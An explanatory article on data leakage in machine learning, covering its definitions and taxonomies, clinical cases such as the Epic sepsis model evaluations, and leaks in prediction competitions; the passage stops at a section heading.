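# Detecting reliance on information a decision system should not be able to use

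## Information a decision system may and may not use

In statistics and machine learning, leakage is the use of information that a predictive system could not have, or should not use, when someone acts on its output. Developers test such systems on past cases whose outcomes are already recorded, and a system that picks up traces of those outcomes can score very well without any ability to predict. Leaks have turned up in hospital software, prediction contests and published research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list of affected work from Princeton University, included 648 papers in 30 fields in May 2024. The problem takes a new form in language models, because the text they learn from may describe the events that a tester asks them to predict.

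### A worked example

Suppose a clinic wants a program to identify patients with an underactive thyroid at their first visit, so that the doctor can order the right blood test early. The developers use last year's records, which list each patient's age, weight, complaints and medicines, and whether a doctor later diagnosed the condition. The diagnosis is the target, the outcome the program has to predict, and everything else in the record is an input. The program learns from most of the records (the training data), and the developers hold back the rest (the test data) to score it. The first visit is the decision time, when someone would use the program's output. The program may not use anything recorded after that visit as an input.

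The medicines include levothyroxine, a hormone that doctors prescribe for an underactive thyroid. The clinic exported its records in December, months after most of the visits, and by then nearly every patient with the diagnosis was taking the drug. The program therefore learns to predict the diagnosis almost entirely from whether a patient takes levothyroxine. It performs very well on the test data, which came from the same export. But when the clinic starts using the program, patients who haven't been diagnosed yet aren't taking the drug, so the program classifies almost everyone as not having the condition.

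AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is one of two measures used often in this field. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a version of the program without the medicines column might give two ill test patients scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient (the exception is the pair with 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

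The Brier score treats the same numbers as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, averaged over all cases:

(0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.158

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who answered 0.5 every time would get 0.25. With the medicines column restored, the program gives 0.95 to the two patients on levothyroxine and 0.05 to the other three. The AUROC rises to 1 and the Brier score drops to 0.0025. The difference between the two sets of scores is inflation, the part of a measured score due to leakage.

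Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a published model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure over the coming year with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were common blood-pressure drugs. The researchers suggested that the model may have been finding people who already had the condition but whose records did not show it yet, and asked for its score without the drugs. Using other data, they measured the effect of a similar problem in a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. Mechanical ventilation usually starts only after admission to intensive care, and the model's AUROC was 0.76 with ventilation among its inputs and 0.64 without it.

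### Legitimacy depends on the goal

Most later work starts from a definition in *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), the longer journal version of a 2011 conference paper. Leakage is defined there as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available to the model. What counts as legitimate depends on the modelling goal, meaning who wants the prediction and for what. Given that goal and a target y, a piece of information x is legitimate if the person who wants the prediction could observe x for the purpose of inferring y. In the paper's notation, x then belongs to the set legit{y}, and a model without leakage uses only information in that set.

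Whatever the goal is, y never belongs to legit{y}. People break this rule even though it seems obvious. *Label leakage unmasked* audited models that screen for autism using public questionnaire data. The total questionnaire score determined which cases were labeled positive, and the inputs included both that score and the individual answers. A model trained on these inputs reproduces the scoring rule and provides no new information about autism.

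Forecasting adds a rule about time, the ban on time machines, which requires x to date from before y. This is slightly too permissive for a system that supports a decision, where x must be available when the decision is made. In the thyroid clinic, the result of a blood test arrives after the first visit but before the diagnosis. The result satisfies the forecasting rule, but a program that advises the doctor at the first visit on whether to order that test can't use it.

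A rule that bans every consequence of the target would be simpler, but it would exclude legitimate information. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues lean towards such a rule when they describe a leaked input as a result of the outcome rather than a cause of it. Tiredness is a consequence of an underactive thyroid, yet a doctor can properly ask about it when making a diagnosis. Levothyroxine, which treats the condition, is a problem because it enters the record only after a doctor has recognised the illness.

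Kaufman and colleagues then turn the definition into a two-stage procedure. During data collection, someone marks every observation so that a developer can later work out whether it is legitimate for a given target. The mark is usually a time stamp, which has to show when a value became known. This may differ from the date the value describes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *three subtle examples of data leakage* gives the example of the energy company Enron. Entering the corrected figure for its 2000 revenue in the 2000 row of a historical dataset makes it look as if investors had that figure in 2000. Hospital data have the same problem. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out that staff finalise an admission's diagnostic codes only after the patient leaves, and that two widely used research databases of hospital records keep no log of how the codes changed.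 Without such a log, later cleaning cannot recover when each code became known.

The other stage is the learn-predict separation. The developer builds each example only from inputs marked as legitimate for that example's target, and trains the model only on examples that are legitimate for every test case. The model then receives the test cases without their targets. The requirement covers whole records as well as single columns, because the way developers cut records can leak the target. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives a common case from work on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Developers cut the records of patients with sepsis at its onset but keep the whole hospital stay for everyone else. Time since admission, a legitimate input in itself, then partly reveals which patients have sepsis.

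The separation is only as reliable as the marks. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, used a framework that fixes an observation time for every student and excludes any input from after it. Two administrative variables from after the outcome still got in, and were discovered only because the first models performed implausibly well. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues claim that no statistical method can reveal leakage, whereas Kaufman and colleagues describe several ways to look for it in data that the developer did not collect. They disagree less than it seems, because statistics can show that a column is suspiciously predictive, but establishing whether it is legitimate requires knowing how and when somebody filled it in.

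### Where leaks get in

Besides a definition of leakage, developers need to know where to look for it. The most widely used classification comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They based it on a survey of errors across the sciences and tested it on studies that predict civil wars. It sorts leaks into three families.

In one, the developer has not kept training and test data separate. In the simplest case, there is no test set, and the developer scores the model on its training records. More often, the developer uses the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose the most useful inputs before splitting it, which lets the test records influence the model. Copying rare cases to balance the data before the split also causes leakage, since copies of the same patient can end up in both sets. Duplicates already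 in the data cause the same problem. *bioLeak* (2026) observes that a duplicate need not contain any direct trace of the outcome. It is enough that the model was trained on a nearly identical case along with its answer.

Another family consists of illegitimate inputs, such as levothyroxine. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide it, because judging whether an input is legitimate requires knowledge of the field and often of the particular problem. Their example is again the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. They object that the model would not have this information for a new patient, and that if it did, the prediction would be trivial.

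In the remaining family, the test set does not come from the population the researcher wants to make a claim about. If a model is meant to predict the future, no test case may be older than any training case; otherwise the model has learned from events that came after the case it is tested on. If a model is meant for new patients, no patient may appear in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that broke this rule when predicting gene mutations from tissue images. They also include sampling bias in this family. For example, a study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than diagnosis in a clinic would be.

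Counting sampling bias as leakage is a stretch. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not do so, but they argue that the cause (a spurious link between inputs and outcome) and the effect (too high a score) are the same. Under Kaufman and colleagues' definition, however, dropping the borderline cases is not leakage, because it gives the model no information about any target. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can solve the problem of an illegitimate input by deleting it, but that remedy will not fix a test set that leaves out the difficult patients.

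### Three reasons to rule information out

Some information is off limits because it does not exist yet when the system decides. Hospital staff finalise diagnostic codes after discharge, so a system cannot use them for decisions during the stay. It also cannot base a diagnosis on a drug that is prescribed only after that diagnosis.

Information can also be available in time but only reflect the judgement that the system was meant to inform. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives an example from programs that read the notes of intensive-care staff. Notes about a move to comfort-focused care or about bereavement support predict very well which patients will die, because the staff have already decided to stop trying to prevent those deaths. Predictions based on this language therefore give no one anything to act on.

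Sometimes a rule forbids a decision system from using information that is available and would help. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing a decision on an applicant's race or religion, and a lender that does so cannot defend itself by showing that the information made its forecasts more accurate.

These reasons are worth separating because they affect a system's scores differently once it goes live. Information that did not exist at decision time is missing in real use, so the score falls. An echo remains available because the staff keep writing their notes, so the model keeps scoring well, but the people it was supposed to help learn nothing from it. Forbidden information also remains available and may make the predictions better, which is why a rule is needed to exclude it. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model on live data without showing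 the output to the people who decide, can therefore expose inputs from the future, but it will not expose an echo or a forbidden input.

### Hard cases

When a patient arrives with chest pain, a doctor may order a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. The order is in the record before any prediction is made, so every rule about timing allows a model to use it. Patients with an order are more likely to be having a heart attack, because doctors order the test when they suspect one. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) examined how well models can predict outcomes from such signs of what doctors suspect. Its models used data from 42.9 million hospital stays, limited to background details and first-day charges, which show what staff did but contain no test results. They predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89,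 compared with 0.95 for a published model with access to full health records. For readmission within 30 days, the figures were 0.71 and 0.77.

The comparison is rough, since the full-record model came from two hospitals and the charges from 973, and similar scores do not prove that two models use the same signal. Still, it shows how much a model can achieve by using doctors' decisions. Relying on those decisions could also do harm. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test, sees a normal result and rules the illness out, while the model still rates the patient as high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

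Whether the order is off limits depends on who uses the prediction. For a manager who has to plan beds, the order is good information, because the manager does not know what the doctor suspects. For the doctor who placed it, the prediction repeats a suspicion the doctor already had. The definition of Kaufman and colleagues can handle this difference only because it ties legitimacy to a goal; a rule based on time stamps alone would allow the order in both cases. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) similarly argues that a ban on information from the future is too blunt for clinical models, and it accepts some label leakage (leakage through an input that records the target or someone's response to it) as appropriate.

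It is harder to decide whether a system may use a proxy for a forbidden attribute. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its files but keeps the postcode, in a city where the two are closely correlated. A narrow reading of the rule allows the postcode, while a broad one forbids anything that stands in for ethnicity. Someone applying the broad reading has to decide how strongly an input must correlate with ethnicity to be forbidden, since in a segregated city almost every input correlates with it slightly. The postcode may also contain information the lender is entitled to use, such as the price of the house that secures the loan. The definition depends on the rule but doesn't specify what the rule should be. Changing the ethnicity on an application would not affect the decision, because the model never received that field. A tester would have to vary the postcode, and even then a change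 in the decision would not show whether the information about ethnicity or the legitimate information had caused it.

The rules of a contest may allow a leak. Packt's *Handling leakage*, a guide to competitions on the platform Kaggle, notes that a leak can lift a contestant up the rankings and leave the sponsor with a solution that is useless or at best mediocre. Under the definition, whether a column is leakage depends on the goal. A contestant who wants to predict the hidden answers may use whatever the rules permit, but the same column is leakage for a sponsor who wants to predict next year's customers or patients. Sometimes contestants cannot judge whether an input is legitimate because they don't know what it is. mathbabe's *columbia data science course week 12 predictive modeling data leakage model evaluation* (2012), notes on a lecture by Claudia Perlich, one of the four people who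 wrote the 2012 definition, describes a "sterile" type of contest that hands out a clean table of data, often with anonymous columns.

### Neighbouring faults

Leakage is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data that do not recur elsewhere. Testing on held-out data reveals overfitting but may not reveal leakage, because the leak is often in the held-out data too. The two overlap when there is no test set, which Kapoor and Narayanan list as a form of leakage and also call a textbook example of overfitting.

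Shortcut learning is reliance on a pattern that happens to correlate with the answer but has little to do with the task, such as the look of images from one hospital's X-ray machine. A leaked input is often a shortcut, but not every shortcut is off limits. The look of an X-ray image is available when the model makes its decision, and relying on it fails only when the model is used at another hospital.

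Leakage makes a score too high from the start, whereas distribution shift (a change in the data after deployment) can invalidate a score that was accurate when it was measured.

### What changes with a language model

The systems discussed so far take a table with named columns. A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its training cutoff is the date of the latest text it was trained on. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that developers publish only approximate cutoff dates. The model uses both the text the user supplies and whatever it has retained from training, and nobody can list what it has retained as they could list the columns of a table. Many models also write out their reasoning before the answer. This reasoning is more text from the same model, and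 a reader cannot assume that it records how the model reached its answer.

Three questions are often confused: whether off-limits information was present, whether the system relied on it, and whether the system acknowledged using it. Suppose a language model is given a letter about a tired patient who has gained weight, and the list of medicines includes levothyroxine, which treats an underactive thyroid. Asked what is wrong, the model replies that the thyroid is probably underactive and cites the tiredness and the weight. A search of the letter is enough to show that the drug was present. Reliance means that the output would have been different had the off-limits information been absent or different, with everything else held fixed. Testing for it takes an experiment, such as a second run without the drug. Acknowledgement is a statement by the model, in its reasoning or its answer, that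 it used the information, and here there was none.

Information can be present without the model relying on it or acknowledging it, and the model can do either without the other. The tiredness and the weight might have been enough for the model to reach its answer, and then it was accurate not to mention the drug. But if the drug determined the answer, the stated reasons are misleading. A model could also mention the drug when it would have given the same answer without it. If the model learned the outcome from its training text, even presence is difficult to establish, because there is no letter to search.

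## Label leakage in medical prediction models

Most medical prediction models produce a score without an explanation, so the questions of presence and reliance apply to them but the question of acknowledgement does not. Hospital staff keep records to treat patients and bill for treatment, and much of what they write down is a response to the illness a model has to predict.

For example, a patient arrives at 8:00 a.m. with a cough. At 10:00, a nurse records a fever and a fast pulse. At 10:30, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, and a lactate test, which can indicate that the tissues are short of oxygen. The patient starts antibiotics at 11:00. At 11:45, a laboratory result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. After the patient goes home, a coder adds the billing code for sepsis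 to the record.

A model that reads the whole record can get the answer from the code. If the developers cut the record off at 11:45, they remove the code but leave the orders. A researcher who then counts the model's 11:40 score as an early warning credits the model for something the doctor had suspected more than an hour earlier.

### Codes that staff assign after discharge

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* tested how well diagnostic codes alone predict death in hospital. The researchers took 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and trained three common types of model on the codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or medicines. On held-out admissions, the models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same database and much more of each record.

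The most influential codes explain the result. In one of the models, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, and a code for brain death by about 113. Codes for palliative care and for an instruction not to resuscitate also ranked near the top. A less obvious example was the code for superficial injury to the cornea, the 17th most important input in another model. The researchers suspect that staff document a scratched eye only when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

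They then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 used that admission's diagnostic codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against. The practice continues in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, which examines how hospital data change over the years and also predicts death in hospital from an admission's own codes.

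The review established that off-limits information was present in those 37 studies. The researchers did not rerun the models without the codes, so it is unknown how much the codes inflated each study's results. The effect may be small where a model had plenty of other good inputs. Some of the codes would also have been legitimate. For example, a doctor usually knows on the first day that a patient has diabetes, because the diagnosis carries over from earlier visits. Hospitals flag conditions that were present on admission, but these flags are not a sound way to separate the two kinds of code, because coders add them only after assigning the codes. The researchers recommend using the time when the record system stored each entry.

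Diagnosis codes cause a different problem when they are the prediction target. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for developers of hospital models, points out that a coded diagnosis carries no time stamp. A developer who uses a sepsis code as the target knows that the patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not when, and so cannot tell which record entries came before it. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers there criticized the developer of one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals for defining sepsis by billing codes alone.

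### The Epic sepsis model

The developer, Epic Systems, makes record software that covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The first version of its sepsis model is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a risk. It scores every hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The model has 50 inputs, and an Epic manager listed medication orders among them in an interview with Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Antibiotics, the main treatment for sepsis, are one of the inputs.

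Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%). The hospital had stored the model's scores, so the researchers could vary which ones they counted. Published tests of sepsis models usually stop counting scores when a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues added a stricter test, which stops at the first sign that staff suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. To set an upper limit, they also counted every score until discharge, including those from after the patient developed sepsis.

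Each test used the patient's highest score in the period to represent the whole stay. This imitates the hospital's alert, which appears the first time a patient's score reaches 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

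In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. Many of the scores that counted in the model's favor on the usual test therefore came after staff had already acted. Without those scores, the model's AUROC was no better than chance.

Moving the cut-off shows whether a model relies on the orders because it removes them from the data without changing the model. A model that relies on the patient's condition should lose only the accuracy it would have gained from physical signs that appeared between the two cut-offs, while one that relies on the orders should lose much more. For a patient who met the criteria before anyone ordered anything, the two cut-offs coincide, so the score cannot change.

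The researchers also moved the cut-off for one type of order at a time. The AUROC dropped furthest, to 0.53, when they stopped at the blood culture, and barely moved, to 0.61, when they stopped at fluids. Kamran and colleagues note that doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the order is a good sign of the doctor's suspicion. But the ranking also partly reflects timing. Fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and half of those orders came at least four minutes after the patient met the criteria, so stopping at fluids removes very few scores.

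### Earlier scores also have less data behind them

Moving the cut-off earlier can remove legitimate information along with the leaked information, so it is not a strict test of reliance. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. With so much less data, a model might do worse even if it did not rely on leaked information.

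Kamran and colleagues checked this by dividing the sepsis patients into five groups according to how many orders they already had when staff first acted. If thin records were the whole explanation, the drop should disappear among the patients with the fullest records. It shrank in those groups but did not disappear. This result gives some support to both sides, since the drop should also shrink as data accumulate if the objection is right.

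Kamran and colleagues also compared the Epic model with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, background details and information from past visits, but not clinicians' orders. When they counted scores until patients met the criteria, the simple model's AUROC was 0.60, close to the Epic model's 0.62. When they counted scores only until the first order, it fell to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with the Epic model's 0.15. If the simple model's drop reflects the difficulty of predicting early, clinicians' orders account for roughly 0.06 of the Epic model's drop. The estimate is rough because different teams built the two models, which differ in more than their access to orders. Kamran and colleagues themselves attribute the Epic model's drop to a combination of reliance on treatment and scarcer data.

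The scoring method may also have contributed to the low AUROC. Patients without sepsis have no onset at which to stop scoring, so their highest score presumably came from the entire stay. Their median stay was 86 hours, which would have produced about 258 scores. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, after at most 15 scores, and the first order usually came even earlier. The highest of 258 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 15 even if the two patients are equally ill. This could explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5, and it would have lowered the simple model's AUROC as well. The 0.47 is therefore poor evidence that the model ranks patients backwards. The evidence for reliance is that the model's AUROC fell more than the simple model's, and this evidence comes from a single hospital.

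### Faster treatment with the alert

A model whose predictions reflect doctors' suspicions could still help patients if its alerts lead somebody to act on those suspicions sooner. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues tested this in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, 2022). They randomly assigned 598 patients to standard care with or without an alert from the Epic model. The alert flagged the patient's record and notified the department's pharmacist. For the other patients, the system only logged when an alert would have appeared, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

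Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5), and staff did not give them more antibiotics or fluids. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that the groups did not differ significantly in length of stay or in deaths in hospital.

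After the Michigan study appeared, Epic cited such results in its defence. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows, and had found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. The second finding is much weaker evidence. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) traces the mortality figure to a study comparing patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. That study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert prevented no deaths.

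The randomised trial and the Michigan study are compatible. An alert that appears only after a doctor has ordered a lactate test can still speed up treatment by getting a pharmacist involved, and the trial did not test the alert without the pharmacist. Tarabichi, quoted by Case Western Reserve University, argued that studies of the score in isolation do not reflect how hospitals would use it. That is a fair point about whether to keep the alert, but it does not help a hospital that bought the model to find patients its doctors miss, because Kamran and colleagues found that the model flagged only one in five sepsis patients before staff had acted.

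### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, it relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began recommending that each hospital first train the model on its own patients. The new version still uses information about medicines and procedures, which can reflect what clinicians already suspect.

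In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's revised sepsis model and more than 100 organisations were still using the original, according to Epic's own figures, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. Up to the time patients met the criteria, the revised model had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, and the original had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. They then moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, much as Kamran and colleagues had done. The revised model's range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspicion.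 This suggests that Epic has removed most of the reliance.

The definition of sepsis in this test makes the result less conclusive. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a standard research definition, under which a patient has sepsis only if there is organ damage and staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore counts as not having it. If the model flagged that patient, the test would record a false alarm, even though hospitals want warnings about such cases. The hospitals were also showing the alerts to staff, so an alert could prompt the culture and antibiotics that later confirmed it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not risen since the new model went live, which is some evidence that the alerts did not have a large effect.

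Dutta and colleagues avoided the influence of alerts by running the revised model silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They applied the cut-offs of Kamran and colleagues under three definitions of sepsis, and concluded that the score did not get significantly worse before clinicians recognised the illness. This conclusion is much less informative for Sepsis-3, because the study dated its onset to the earliest culture or antibiotics, so stopping at the first culture or antibiotic order removes almost no data. Stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

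Even that fall is hard to interpret, because another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), rose from 0.24 to 0.38. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged patients who have the condition, averaged over all thresholds, and it tends to rise when the condition is more common. The remaining patients may therefore have been a sicker group that would be harder for any model to tell apart. Better evidence for the revised model comes from SEP-1, a sepsis definition that American hospitals use for quality reports and that dates onset from the patient's condition. Under SEP-1, the AUROC started at 0.94 and fell only slightly when the researchers ended the evaluation at cultures or antibiotics.

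These scores are also high partly because many of the comparisons were easy. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about two thirds of the visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home. Among admitted patients, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

The outcome can also leak into the scoring procedure, even when it never reaches the model. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model silently on 31,951 hospital stays. They first used the usual method of one score per stay, taking the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, but choosing the period this way requires already knowing the outcome. When they instead evaluated the score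 at each hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

In this study, the usual method of taking the highest score made the model look better, because patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours and had little time to trigger a false alert. At Michigan, where such patients stayed for days, the same method probably made the model look worse. The 0.62 is also low for the revised version. Tuttle and colleagues tested it without local training, while Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals had trained it on their own patients, found between 0.75 and 0.85 when they evaluated individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon.

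### A leak in the length of the record

*A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where deleting a suspicious column would not have helped. Developers at Duke University's health system built an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a series of measurements in order, to predict whether a child would develop sepsis within the next six hours. They trained it on 17,491 hospital visits from 2016 to 2020, of which 464 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.936 on held-out records and 0.937 on 6,545 visits from the following 18 months.

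The team then ran a two-month silent trial, in which the model received new data every 15 minutes and its alarms went to the developers. Based on the earlier tests, they expected about two alarms a day, but the model raised about 30. It raised an alarm for almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

The cause was that the team had cut the records of children with sepsis at onset but kept the others until discharge, a common practice in sepsis research. Before the cut, stays with sepsis averaged 459.6 hours and the others averaged 77.3 hours. After the cut, the sepsis records averaged 39.6 hours, so a short record became a sign of sepsis.

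Record length was not an input to the model, but the model could still infer it. Each record had to fill 168 hourly slots, so the developers padded shorter ones with zeros. The network also included layer normalisation, which rescales a set of numbers by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Adding zeros lowers a record's average, so the average carries information about the record's length.

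As a simplified example, suppose every real hour produces the value 1 and every padded hour produces 0. A 40-hour record has an average of 40/168, or about 0.24, and a 77-hour record has an average of about 0.46. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns the value 1 into about 1.8 in the short record and 1.1 in the long one. The rest of the network therefore receives different values for two children with identical measurements, and the difference depends only on the length of their records.

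This also explains the alarms in the emergency department. A child who has just arrived has an hour of data and 167 hours of padding, which the model scored as an extreme case of sepsis. When the team retrained the network without layer normalisation, its AUROC on the old records was 0.782. That might still suggest a useful model, but the AUPRC fell from 0.440 to 0.01, so nearly all its alarms would have been false.

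Testing on later patients can show whether a model still works after patients or treatments have changed, but it had not exposed this leak because the team prepared the later records in the same way, with the outcomes already known. The model again received each record all at once, and the short records again belonged to the children with sepsis. In live use, data arrive hour by hour and nobody knows where to cut off the record.

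Clinicians place orders based on their own judgement even when they cannot see a model's scores, so a silent trial alone would not have exposed the original Epic model's reliance on those orders. Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model silently and still had to compare its scores with the times of clinicians' first orders.

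## Leaks in prediction competitions

In a prediction competition, an organiser publishes training data with the answers and test data without them. Entrants submit predictions for the test cases, and a public leaderboard ranks them by score. The people who prepare the data know the test answers, so their choices about which records to include, delete or sort can depend on those answers. Thousands of entrants search the same data for anything that raises their score. A contestant who finds a leak can win with it, and so has more reason to look for one than a hospital developer who gets a surprisingly good result. Claudia Perlich, who has both won and organised contests, called leakage the contestant's best friend and the organiser's worst nightmare in a lecture recorded by mathbabe.

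### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

In 2008, Siemens organised the KDD Cup, a long-running data-mining contest, and asked entrants to find breast cancer in mammograms. Its software had already marked suspicious spots in each image and described each with 117 numbers, which Siemens did not explain. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer.

In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) describe how they won both of the contest's tasks. While exploring the data, they noticed that the cancer rate depended on the patient's ID number.

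| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The same pattern held in the test data. The winners guessed that Siemens had combined records from different institutions, such as a screening centre and a treatment centre. The organisers later explained that they had combined records from different periods to get more cancer cases.

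One task was to rank the suspicious spots. Entries were scored on the share of cancer patients they found while raising between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, with a maximum score of 0.1. In the team's own tests, adding the ID group to a simple model raised its score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, which means it found about 88% of the cancer patients instead of 83%. The gain was about as large as the team's winning margin. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) reports that the team's final entry scored 0.0933 and the runner-up 0.089.

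The leak helped far more in the other task, which was to list as many healthy patients as possible. A single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Without the ID, the team's models could typically list only about 200 patients before making a mistake, but with it the team submitted a list of 1,020.

Deleting the ID column would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues suspected that the images differed between the groups, for example in their average shade of grey, so they trained a model to identify a patient's ID group from the 117 numbers alone. They used only non-cancerous spots so that the model could not identify a group by its cancer rate. The model identified the lowest ID group with an AUROC of 0.865 and the highest ID group with an AUROC of 0.75. A model built without the IDs could therefore still have partly identified where a patient's record came from,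 and the team concluded that every score in the contest was probably too high.

Removing the IDs would also have made it harder to ensure that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. *Target Leakage in Machine Learning* (Guts, 2018) gives the example of a dataset with four times as many images as patients. Perlich and colleagues split the data by patient in their own tests, which requires knowing which patient each image belongs to.

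### Traces of a deleted answer

Organisers often have to delete the answer from records that contain it, and the deletion can leave a trace. Perlich describes an example from work at Amazon, where a model had to predict which customers bought jewellery from what they spent on everything else. The model learned that customers who had spent nothing on other products were very likely to have bought jewellery. The database included only people who had bought something, so anyone with no other purchases must have bought jewellery.

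The same thing happened in a 2008 contest run by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Entrants had to identify hospital records with a diagnosis code for pneumonia. Each record had room for four codes. The organisers deleted the pneumonia code wherever it appeared and, according to mathbabe, moved the remaining codes left to close the gap. But if a record was marked as medical and had no codes left, its only diagnosis must have been pneumonia. If all four spaces were full, the organisers had probably deleted nothing.

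Rosset and colleagues won this contest too, with an AUROC of 0.88. They estimated that a model using only the leak would have scored 0.84, enough to beat the runner-up's 0.83. They had found the leak by examining the data and had given their model an input describing it. When they removed that input, the score stayed at 0.88, apparently because the program that automatically built their other inputs had also captured the leak. Other entrants may have used the leak without knowing it.

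One model's AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when the team treated each possible number of codes as a separate category instead of entering the number as a quantity. With a quantity, the predicted risk can only rise or fall steadily as the number of codes increases, while with categories the model can single out the records with none. Rosset and colleagues suggest that such a large gain from such a small change should make a developer suspicious.

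### Answers in the order of the rows

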